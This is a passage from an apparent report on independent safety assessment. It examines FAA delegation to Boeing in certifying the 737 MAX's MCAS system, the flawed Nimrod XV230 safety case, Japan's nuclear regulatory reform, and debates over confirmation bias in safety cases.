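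The change in the law mattered as much as the change of organisation. The amended reactor law lets the new authority require existing plants to meet current standards, which is known as backfitting, and order a plant that falls short to stop operating or make changes. A new finding about tsunamis can therefore lead to a legal order, whereas NISA had relied on requests and encouragement. Amano wrote approvingly that the reform gave regulators "clearer responsibilities and greater authority", in a passage that Vande Putte, Ulrich and Burnie (2015) quote in their Greenpeace critique of the IAEA's report.

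The power to order upgrades would have helped the examiner who saw the 8.6-metre figure in September 2009 only if his section heads had decided to use it. They would still have had to judge how much evidence was enough, and would have seen only the calculations TEPCO chose to show them. TEPCO has been slower to change than the law. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of a private commission's report, judges that the company's reform is still only midway.

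## Aviation delegates and the Boeing 737 MAX

Japan's nuclear regulator saw only the tsunami calculations that TEPCO chose to show it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depended on Boeing in much the same way, and had also authorised Boeing employees to do much of the FAA's checking. In March 2017, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the newest version of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. Boeing had given the MAX new flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot command. False sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people on board.

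Much of the technical detail comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, led the review's team of 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The FAA members had played no part in certifying the aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is harsher and accuses the FAA of regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

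### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified private people. Under the older arrangement, the FAA appoints individual engineers, often employees of the manufacturer, to approve particular kinds of technical data. Under the newer one, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a unit inside the company, and the company chooses and manages the unit's members. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people.

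A delegate makes "findings of compliance", which are official conclusions that part of a design meets a rule. When a delegate signs a finding, it counts as the FAA's own. The term means nearly the opposite in rail and nuclear reviews, where a finding is a concern.

The FAA decides which rules apply to an aircraft and issues the certificate. In between, the manufacturer writes certification plans, each explaining how it will show that one part of the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA can retain a plan and approve the work itself, or delegate the plan. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of the 87 plans for the MAX, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, which describes a timeline by the US Transportation Department's Inspector General. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all 91. The Joint Authorities Technical Review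 gives a higher starting share, about 40%, but also says that the FAA later delegated plans it had first retained. Those plans included safety documents on MCAS.

The FAA's Boeing office had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. They had to approve whatever the FAA had not delegated to Boeing and also supervise the 1,500 people in Boeing's unit. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two of the office's technical staff, some of them new to the work.

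In Europe, by contrast, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency approves the manufacturer's design organisation as a whole, under Part 21 of the EU's aviation safety rules. The organisation must check its own compliance independently. It employs compliance verification engineers, who sign for the company and may not verify their own work. The agency then decides which documents to examine itself. This makes it easier to see what the agency has not examined, because nobody at the company signs on the agency's behalf. But verification engineers still have the same employer as the designers, and can face the same pressure.

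### How severity sets the evidence

A manufacturer starts its safety analysis by listing the ways each function could fail and grading each failure by its likely effect. The grade determines how often the failure is allowed to happen.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | A significantly smaller safety margin | 10⁻⁵ |
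| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

In the first section's imaginary fleet of 1,000 airliners, a particular hazardous failure would happen about once every three years if it occurred as often as its target allows. That is a hundred times as often as the target for a catastrophic failure allows.

The manufacturer then writes a system safety assessment to show that the design meets these targets. Since nobody can test for a rate of 10⁻⁹, engineers mostly calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. If a failure is graded catastrophic, the designer must also assume that any single part can fail, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive. A more reliable sensor can't satisfy that requirement, so the designer has to add a second sensor and compare the two, or limit what the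 system can do in response to a false reading.

The whole scheme therefore depends on the judgement made in the first step, when each failure is graded. For many failures, the grade depends on what the pilots will do next.

### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Without MCAS, it might not have met the rules on handling in steep, fast turns, which test pilots fly but airline pilots hardly ever do. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

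MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no voting between sensors and no limit on the system's control of the aircraft that was strict enough for the danger a failure posed.

During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed, and extended MCAS to cover that case. Air pushes less hard on the tail of a slow aircraft, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. MCAS could move it about 0.6 degrees per activation in the original version and about 2.5 degrees in the final one, according to the usual published figures.

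Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it. The review team disagreed because the MAX's version differed in important ways. The team also thought that if the FAA had known the details, it would probably have required a special paper on using the stabiliser in this way. Such a paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column.

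### Four seconds

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false activation within four seconds. The figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, under which test pilots must wait before correcting a deliberate fault, usually one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. Manufacturers seem to have used this waiting time to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond.

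MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. At that rate the original version would have reached its 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds and stopped, so a slow pilot would have faced the same problem as a quick one. The final version needed about nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees. A pilot who took that long would have more than twice as much movement to correct as one who took four. The change that made MCAS stronger therefore also made the four-second assumption much more important.

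In 2016, after Boeing strengthened MCAS, a revised hazard assessment concluded that a false activation would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react, because the pilot could not then regain control. Boeing kept its assumption that pilots would react in four seconds and did not submit the revised assessment to the FAA, according to The Columbian. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also describes a 10-second test scenario that one of Boeing's pilots considered catastrophic.

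The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study to support the FAA's assumptions about how quickly pilots recognise and react to a malfunction. The three-second reaction time dates back at least to 1968 guidance, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In several later FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and deal with a malfunction. A NASA study found that working airline pilots were also substantially slower than the times in the guidance, even when they expected the event. Yet a manufacturer had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

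Unlike test pilots, the crews of the two accident flights did not know which fault was coming or what to do about it. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off other warnings that compete for attention, and Boeing's analysis did not adequately consider them. Nobody designed a test of how ordinary crews would cope with MCAS, because Boeing had not identified it as needing one. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience with the previous 737, but the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

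Repeated activations made the problem worse. Boeing concluded that several activations were no more dangerous than one because it assumed the crew would fully undo each one before the next. But if a pilot undoes only 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser is 3 degrees out of position after three activations, which is further than a single activation could move it.

If the pilots switched off the electric trim before undoing the stabiliser's movement, they had to turn a wheel by hand to undo it. The wheel gets harder to turn the faster the aircraft is flying and the further the stabiliser has moved. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force, so a pilot who practised in it would have found the wheel easier to turn than in the aircraft.

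### What the assumption was worth

With a pilot who always reacted in time, Boeing could grade the malfunction as hazardous, not catastrophic, and the target became 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Boeing then took credit for how rarely an aircraft flies in the conditions where the malfunction would be most dangerous, which it put at 1 in 1,000. On those terms, the malfunction itself could happen once in every 10,000 hours:

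10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

The review team objected to the second step. The figure of 1 in 1,000 came from guidance on rating how an aircraft handles, and the team thought it was meant to help choose which cases to test in flight. Using it to meet a reliability target was not standard practice. Both accidents happened shortly after take-off, in an ordinary phase of flight, so the rarity of extreme manoeuvres did not protect against them.

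Together, the two assumptions raised the equipment's allowed probability of failure by a factor of 100,000, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴. The assumption about the pilot's reaction time accounted for a factor of only 100, but by lowering the grade from catastrophic to hazardous, it also let Boeing argue that one sensor was reliable enough. A catastrophic grade would have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

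An assessor could have challenged the four-second figure without accident data. Asking for its source would have led to a test-flight instruction, and asking what happened at ten seconds would have led to the revised hazard assessment. Boeing could have answered with a proper simulator study using ordinary airline crews, but only if the people running it were free to report a bad result. The Senate Commerce Committee later found that, during the work to return the MAX to service, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilot reactions to an MCAS failure.

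### An assessment of an earlier design

Revision C of Boeing's software requirements for MCAS covered only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D, during flight tests, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The system safety assessment covered the requirements only up to Revision C. Boeing reasoned that adding low speeds did not require a new assessment because high speed was the critical case.

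The Joint Authorities Technical Review team saw no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. The Inspector General's timeline lists a revised hazard assessment in 2016, which seems to conflict with this unless the team never received that document or did not count it as an analysis of the software. Either way, the assessment that Boeing submitted described a less powerful system than the one it built.

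Boeing also analysed what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working while the other gave a false reading. It rated this combination catastrophic but very unlikely. Because it had already covered the worst case, it did not examine a single false reading separately, and did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a single false reading far more dangerous than before, so the combined failure, though still the worst case, no longer contributed most of the risk. If each sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, for example, two independent failures in the same hour have a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, while the failure of one particular sensor is 100,000 times more likely.

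European officials had recommended that Boeing submit this analysis as certification evidence. Boeing treated it as an internal document, so the FAA was not required to review it and never received it.

### Who knew about the stronger version

Some FAA staff knew that MCAS had changed, according to the Inspector General's findings reported by The Columbian and Courthouse News.

| FAA staff | Their part in certification | What they knew of the change |
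|---|---|---|
| Test pilots | Flew the aircraft in the final months | Aware of it |
| Engineer reviewing the safety assessment | Recommended delegating oversight of the system to Boeing | Unaware |
| Official responsible for the flight manual decision | Agreed to remove all mention of MCAS | Believed MCAS was as originally designed |
| Staff approving pilot training | Set the level of training airlines needed | Unaware |

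The engineer's case is the most troubling. The FAA had kept the safety assessment for itself, as a regulator should with a critical document. It then handed the work to Boeing's delegates on the recommendation of the engineer, who did not know that the system had become much stronger. The Inspector General's account is far more specific about what the FAA staff knew than about which delegates had seen the final version.

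Boeing had reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. Its customers, especially Southwest Airlines, wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training. According to the minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting, officials decided to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system so that the FAA would not demand more training. As a result, MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" in certification, according to the Inspector General, quoted in *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator, report says* (Reuters, in The National).

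Even without that decision, most readers would have struggled to understand MCAS from the paperwork. The FAA certified the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft, which let Boeing leave unaffected parts out of the new assessment. Many of the certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread over several of them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. The summary arrived just before FAA flight testing began, too late to influence the design.

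Each Boeing team wrote the safety assessment for the system it was designing. The review team could not establish whether Boeing had an independent safety group to bring these assessments together. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots, who depended on the same scattered documents, to judge how the whole aircraft worked.

The FAA once raised the concern that the many small differences between the MAX and its predecessor could together require more pilot training. Boeing replied that its earlier projects offered no precedent for considering cumulative effects and that the guidance did not require it. Both points may have been true, but neither addressed whether pilots would need the training. The FAA accepted the reply on 26 January 2016, much as the Cambrian assessor had accepted the wrong document from Ansaldo STS.

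### Between the two crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual for when the stabiliser moves by itself. In January 2019, the FAA began its own detailed analysis of MCAS. Several of its certification engineers said this was the first time anyone had given them a full account of the system.

The FAA's draft report concluded that an independent reviewer of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked or how it might interact with other systems. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed in March. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that the managers then left it unfinished because they considered it "overtaken by events".

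The FAA did more than Japan's regulator had, since it at least issued an order after the first sign of danger. But the order relied on pilots recognising the fault and reacting to it, an assumption the first crash had called into question.

### Pressure on delegates

A delegate owes loyalty to the FAA when doing delegated work, but the manufacturer pays them and decides their promotions and next assignment. FAA rules require the company to protect delegates from undue pressure. Midway through the MAX's certification, the Inspector General surveyed Boeing engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf, and many felt that managers put such pressure on them.

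Other evidence supports the survey. The FAA's Boeing office interviewed delegates, confirmed that pressure was a problem and required Boeing to correct it. In November 2018 the FAA took formal compliance action over pressure at several Boeing sites, according to the Inspector General's report as quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two cases alleging pressure on delegates or interference with their work, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

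Managers can pressure delegates without threatening them. The Inspector General documented cases in which managers pushed for a quick finding of compliance "without sufficient time to perform a review". In whistleblower accounts collected by the Senate Commerce Committee, one engineer ran conformity tests on engines for the FAA while also preparing the engines to pass them. Even if Boeing had given him more time, he would still have been checking his own work.

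Delegates also had trouble reaching the FAA. Under Boeing's procedures, they had to try to resolve a difficulty inside the company first. They could contact an FAA engineer directly only about technical matters, to understand an agreed method of showing compliance, and they then had to give Boeing a summary of the conversation. A worried delegate needs to be able to talk to the regulator without telling a manager, even if each of these steps may have seemed like good administration. The same applies to anyone who reviews from inside a company, including evaluators embedded at an AI developer.

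This evidence does not show that any particular delegate approved MCAS against their better judgement. Those who signed may have believed as sincerely as the designers did that pilots would respond within four seconds. If so, a better-protected delegate would have signed too, and only someone with different experience, such as a specialist in how people behave in emergencies, might have refused. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that the FAA had very few of these specialists.

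FAA staff were under pressure as well. Gates quotes the Inspector General's description of a culture in the FAA's Boeing office "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules". The MAX's schedule could have caused the kind of common cause failure that British nuclear inspectors look for, since it affected Boeing's designers, its delegates and the officials who supervised them.

### The case for delegation

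Most aviation authorities delegate because the people who best understand a new flight control system usually work for the company that designed it. A regulator that employed 1,500 specialists of its own would have to outbid manufacturers for them, and the specialists' knowledge would soon go out of date once they stopped designing aircraft. Jovicic used a similar argument to defend in-house assessors on Europe's railways.

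The safety record also supports delegation. Hart's covering letter for the review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. The FAA achieved that record while delegating much of its work, and the review team did not think the amount of delegation was dangerous in itself, provided the FAA stayed involved.

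Aviation's low crash rate is a strong argument against abolishing delegation, but a weaker one for the way the FAA ran it at Boeing. The record reflects everything that keeps aircraft safe, including good pilots, maintenance and decades of correcting faults after earlier accidents. It includes relatively few cases like the MAX, in which a company added powerful new software to an old design and described it as a small change, so the overall crash rate could stay low for years even if the method of reviewing such changes was poor.

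Replacing delegates with officials would not necessarily have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames grossly insufficient oversight. But even an official with plenty of time would have received a safety assessment that was based on Revision C and left out the assumptions. FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had become stronger, but the engineers who needed that information did not get it. More officials would have helped only if Boeing had also had to tell them about every change, and if someone had been responsible for asking how each change affected the original safety argument.

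*Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the February 2021 final audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which is a partial defence of the people involved. But the process let the manufacturer decide which changes were significant, so any danger it underestimated received the least scrutiny.

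### The reforms since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act strengthened staffing in the FAA division that oversees Boeing and allowed larger penalties for companies that pressure delegates. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. It also bars the FAA from delegating certain decisions on critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. If that rule had applied to MCAS, an FAA official would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds before delegating the safety assessment.

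The FAA appointed a separate team of safety, systems and flight test experts for the redesign of MCAS. Its work appears in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The new software compares readings from both sensors. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020.

The act also required an expert panel to examine safety culture and delegation. The panel held more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on seven surveys, according to its report, which the FAA published in February 2024. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Boeing had changed how it managed its delegates, and the panel credited this with reducing opportunities for interference, The Air Current reports. But delegates still doubted that they could raise concerns without retaliation. Niles explains in *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight* that managers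 could still punish delegates by affecting their salary or seniority.

A company can promise not to retaliate, but a delegate who receives a small pay rise can rarely prove that retaliation was the reason. Only employing delegates outside the company could remove this worry entirely, but that would lose some of the expertise that justifies delegation. In its September 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

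By then the FAA's oversight of Boeing was under scrutiny again. In January 2024 a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because it had been installed improperly. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) judged the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production "not effective", according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*. The audit covered production, so it is not evidence that the new rules for approving designs had failed, but it does suggest that the FAA's difficulty in supervising Boeing went beyond one piece of software.

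The Inspector General's 2021 audit made 14 recommendations, and the FAA said it would complete them all by 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2021). In June 2026 the DOT Office of Inspector General still listed two as open. One is to improve procedures in the FAA group that advises on pilot training and operations, which had not known how strong MCAS had become. The other is to update the FAA's rule on changes to existing aircraft to properly address new technology in old designs. The FAA had warned in 2021 that harmonising its rules with those of foreign authorities would take time.

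## The independent adviser and the Nimrod safety case

FAA engineers judged the 737 MAX partly from documents that described a weaker version of MCAS. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, signed off the manufacturer's work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A duct had ignited the fuel. The safety case had listed a fire at that duct as a hazard, but nobody had properly assessed it.

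Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, investigated the loss for the Defence Secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Most of what follows comes from its executive summary, which a training company reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of his staff from the ministry, but still considers the review independent. Its harsh criticism of the ministry supports that view.

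### Fuel beside a hot duct

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner. Its manufacturers introduced the danger in three steps. In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to start another. In about 1979, British Aerospace connected the duct to a supplementary conditioning pack (SCP), which cooled equipment on board. In about 1989, it fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. The first two changes put part of this ducting, which could reach 400°C, in a dry bay, a space beside a fuel tank that should contain no fuel. The third added a new way for fuel to get into the bay.

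Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew of Nimrod XV230 received two warnings almost at once, less than 90 seconds after the aircraft finished refuelling. They could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic system to put it out. The aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, six minutes after the first warning.

Enemy forces nearby cut short the investigation at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. An RAF Board of Inquiry still had photographs and recordings, and Haddon-Cave accepted its findings as a sound basis for his own. He had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking coupling the next most likely source.

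BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The source of the fuel may never be known, but that does not excuse the safety case. An assessor could have identified the fire risk without knowing which pipe would leak, because fuel could reach the bay, the duct was hot enough to ignite it and nothing there would put out the fire.

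### An adviser without a clear job

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems had started work on the Nimrod safety case in 2001 and wrote the first two phases. Its customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, managed the aircraft and carried out the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* puts the cost of the work at £400,000.

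Nobody seems to have settled what QinetiQ had to do. Haddon-Cave blames the project team for failing to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and QinetiQ for never clarifying its role. The Cambrian assessor's remit had gaps, but anyone who read it could have seen them. An adviser with no clear remit can reassure everyone at a meeting just by attending, even if it has checked nothing.

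The ministry did have advice on hiring independent safety auditors, in the 75-page *Guidance for Integrated Project Teams for Use in Contracting*, which the Safety Management Offices Group issued on 1 June 2004. By then, BAE Systems had nearly finished its part of the Nimrod's safety case.

The RAF crews and engineers at Kinloss, the Nimrod's base in Scotland, were the people most likely to know where the aircraft leaked, but they had no part in writing the safety case. Very few even knew it existed, according to Haddon-Cave (2017) in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry.

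### The handover in 2004

BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning they still needed work, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning they had no risk category. Some had both labels, so between 40% and 70% of the list was incomplete. Hazard H73, a fire started by the cross-feed and SCP duct, was both open and unclassified. For many hazards, the company had offered only a vague recommendation for further work.

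At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and asked no intelligent questions at any of the main meetings. It later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. The project team also signed it off without reading the reports carefully. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said the sign-off happened "on a warm afternoon" during a PowerPoint session.

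The project team then had to decide whether the outstanding risks were acceptable. Its managers had given the safety case to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. The team classed H73 as "Tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave calls manifestly inadequate. Air Commodore George Baber, who led the team, told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly if people had known then what they knew later, according to a BBC report copied in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion*. Some details, including new evidence about the refuelling overflow, emerged only after the crash, but the duct hazard was already on the list that the team had paid for.

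QinetiQ's failure was easier to avoid than those of the Cambrian assessor and the FAA, who both lacked crucial information. BAE Systems misled its customer in the meetings, but its reports must have shown that work was missing, since QinetiQ and the project team were criticised for not reading them. A reviewer who only counted the open hazards could have refused to sign. Recognising the fire risk would have taken more skill, but an unassessed hazard that could destroy the aircraft was an obvious one to examine first.

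Each organisation could also be reassured by the others. The project team had the original manufacturer writing the case and an independent adviser at the meetings. QinetiQ could see that the manufacturer was confident and the customer was satisfied. In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave said one of the assumptions behind the accident was that the ministry could relax once it had given the job to the manufacturer.

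### Thirty years of flying

Haddon-Cave found that many people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. When everyone already believes an aircraft is safe, writing its safety case seems like mere paperwork, and reading it carefully seems like a waste of time.

Thirty years sounds like a long test, but even a perfect record over that time would have shown rather little. If a fleet loses an aircraft to fire once every T years on average, its chance of going 30 years without such a loss is roughly

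e^(−30/T).

A fleet that loses an aircraft every 43 years on average has about a 50% chance of going 30 years without a loss. Even a fleet that loses one every ten years on average has about a 5% chance. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, an observer who knew only that the last 30 years had passed without a loss should have given no better than even odds that the next 30 would too.

The aircraft had also changed. By 2004, it had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about 15 years, so half the record predated the modification that probably let the fuel into the bay. The RAF had used the Nimrod heavily only since the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Maintenance problems were increasing as the aircraft aged, and the ministry kept postponing its retirement.

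The Nimrod's record was less reassuring than it looked. The aircraft had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which Haddon-Cave calls an example of the "normalisation of deviance", where people stop worrying about a fault because nothing bad has followed from it. If each leak had a 1 in 200 chance of reaching a hot duct and catching fire, a fleet with 100 leaks would still have a 61% chance of no fire. Someone who counted only crashes would then think the aircraft was safe, even though its safety had depended 100 times on where the fuel went.

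In November 2004, the SCP duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still unfinished, so there was time to look at the duct again.

Technical standards can encourage too much trust in past use. IEC 61508, for example, lets engineers reuse software in a new application if it is "proven in use". A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 email discussion among safety engineers, thought the requirements for this were weak. The Nimrod shows that a claim based on past use should require a record of faults and near misses as well as accidents, and evidence that neither the system nor its use has changed much.

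The ministry was also under pressure to save money, and its logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod had warned of low staffing, declining experience and "perceived overstretch generally", according to *The Nimrod Review*. A busy official who believes an aircraft is safe will probably not spend a week reading reports to check. Haddon-Cave criticised ten individuals, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Eight had worked on the safety case, and the other two were senior figures who had presided over the cuts.

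### Leveson's objection to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who ran the 27-version software experiment with John Knight, thinks safety cases encourage this mindset. In a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is, and may never look for the test that would show otherwise. The reader has no way of knowing that such a test was possible.

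The bias can then spread to the assessor. In *NYTimes* (2014), another email discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that a regulator adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when it should be opposing them. Dallas's advice that nuclear inspectors first form their own idea of a good case is partly a defence against this.

Leveson's remedy is for the safety engineer to try to show that the system is unsafe. The designers have already done their best to make it safe, so repeating their reasoning adds little. On the Nimrod, a reviewer taking this approach might have listed every place that fuel could reach, every surface hot enough to ignite it and every space without fire protection. The dry bay would have been on all three lists. Reviewers have since taken a similarly adversarial approach to an AI developer's safety case.

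Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. But they reject some criticisms that rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. BAE Systems wrote the Nimrod's safety case about three decades after the aircraft entered service, when the basic design was long settled. The accident is therefore weaker evidence against safety cases that engineers write alongside a design and use to change it.

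Other engineers doubted that safety cases were more prone to confirmation bias than other methods. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked in *NYTimes* in February 2014 why aviation's delegates did not suffer from the bias "in spades" if it was such a big problem. Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX at the time, and reviewers accepted some of the company's most important assumptions. This weakens his example but supports his broader point, since the American system relies mainly on showing compliance with rules, and its reviewers still failed to challenge the designers.

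A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of system, and saw no difference in how assessors approached it. This is one experienced person's impression. To measure any difference, researchers would need to have similar systems assessed under each method and find a way to count the hazards each group of assessors missed.

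Leveson's remedy also has a problem. A system can be acceptably safe even if the argument for its safety has many flaws, as a contributor pointed out in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*. A reviewer who tries to show that an aircraft is unsafe will nearly always find something, and somebody then has to decide whether it is bad enough to ground the aircraft. That decision needs an argument about how much risk is acceptable, which is much of what a safety case is for.

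*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists three criticisms of safety cases besides confirmation bias: their authors get little guidance on building a good argument, they depend on the surrounding regulatory culture, and they deal poorly with uncertainty. The Nimrod safety case depended heavily on a culture of challenge that the ministry did not have.

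According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave's own position was more moderate. He thought military safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety", but he called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly and wanted the ministry to keep them.

The Nimrod safety case fits the proponents' explanation better than Leveson's. QinetiQ did not read the reports, and that would have defeated any method of review, including an adversarial one that listed ways to lose the aircraft. But people who expect the answer to be "safe" have less reason to read the reports, so the bias Leveson describes may have partly caused the poor execution.

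### Risk Cases and seven traps

In December 2009, the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), his statement welcoming the decision. The most important recommendation was a new independent regulator for military airworthiness, under a senior officer. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) also mentions changes to the management of airworthiness and to the ministry's relationship with industry. By 2013, Haddon-Cave was praising the new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, for its rapid progress, though he was not a neutral judge because he had proposed it.

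Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk rather than assume the system was safe. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had made a similar suggestion. They thought a case should argue that the risks are under control and point out where they are not, because no system is absolutely safe. Requiring authors to list weaknesses goes some way towards Leveson's remedy, because it makes them look for weaknesses.

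Haddon-Cave wanted the new cases to be short and easy to understand, and he wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to have a major role in writing them. The regulator would own each case, and either the regulator or the armed services would write it. This would keep knowledge of the risks inside the armed forces, but it conflicts with practice in rail and nuclear power, where the company owns the case and somebody else judges it. A regulator that wrote its own Risk Case would need another assessor to review it.

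In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave recommended Kelly's article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which describes seven traps.

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Apologetic safety case | The authors make excuses for a flaw to avoid a redesign |
| Document-centric view | They set out to produce a document, not a convincing argument |
| Approximation to the truth | They leave out awkward details |
| Prescriptive safety case | They pile up routine detail that does not amount to an argument |
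| Shelf-ware | Nobody opens the case again |
| Imbalance of skills | There are people who can write the case but too few who can challenge it |
| Illusion of pictures | Complicated diagrams make everyone overconfident |

Kelly's example of an approximation to the truth is a diagram that cites the hazard log for its claim that all identified hazards have acceptable safeguards. The obvious check is to read the log, and anyone who did so for the Nimrod would have found 40% of the hazards still open.

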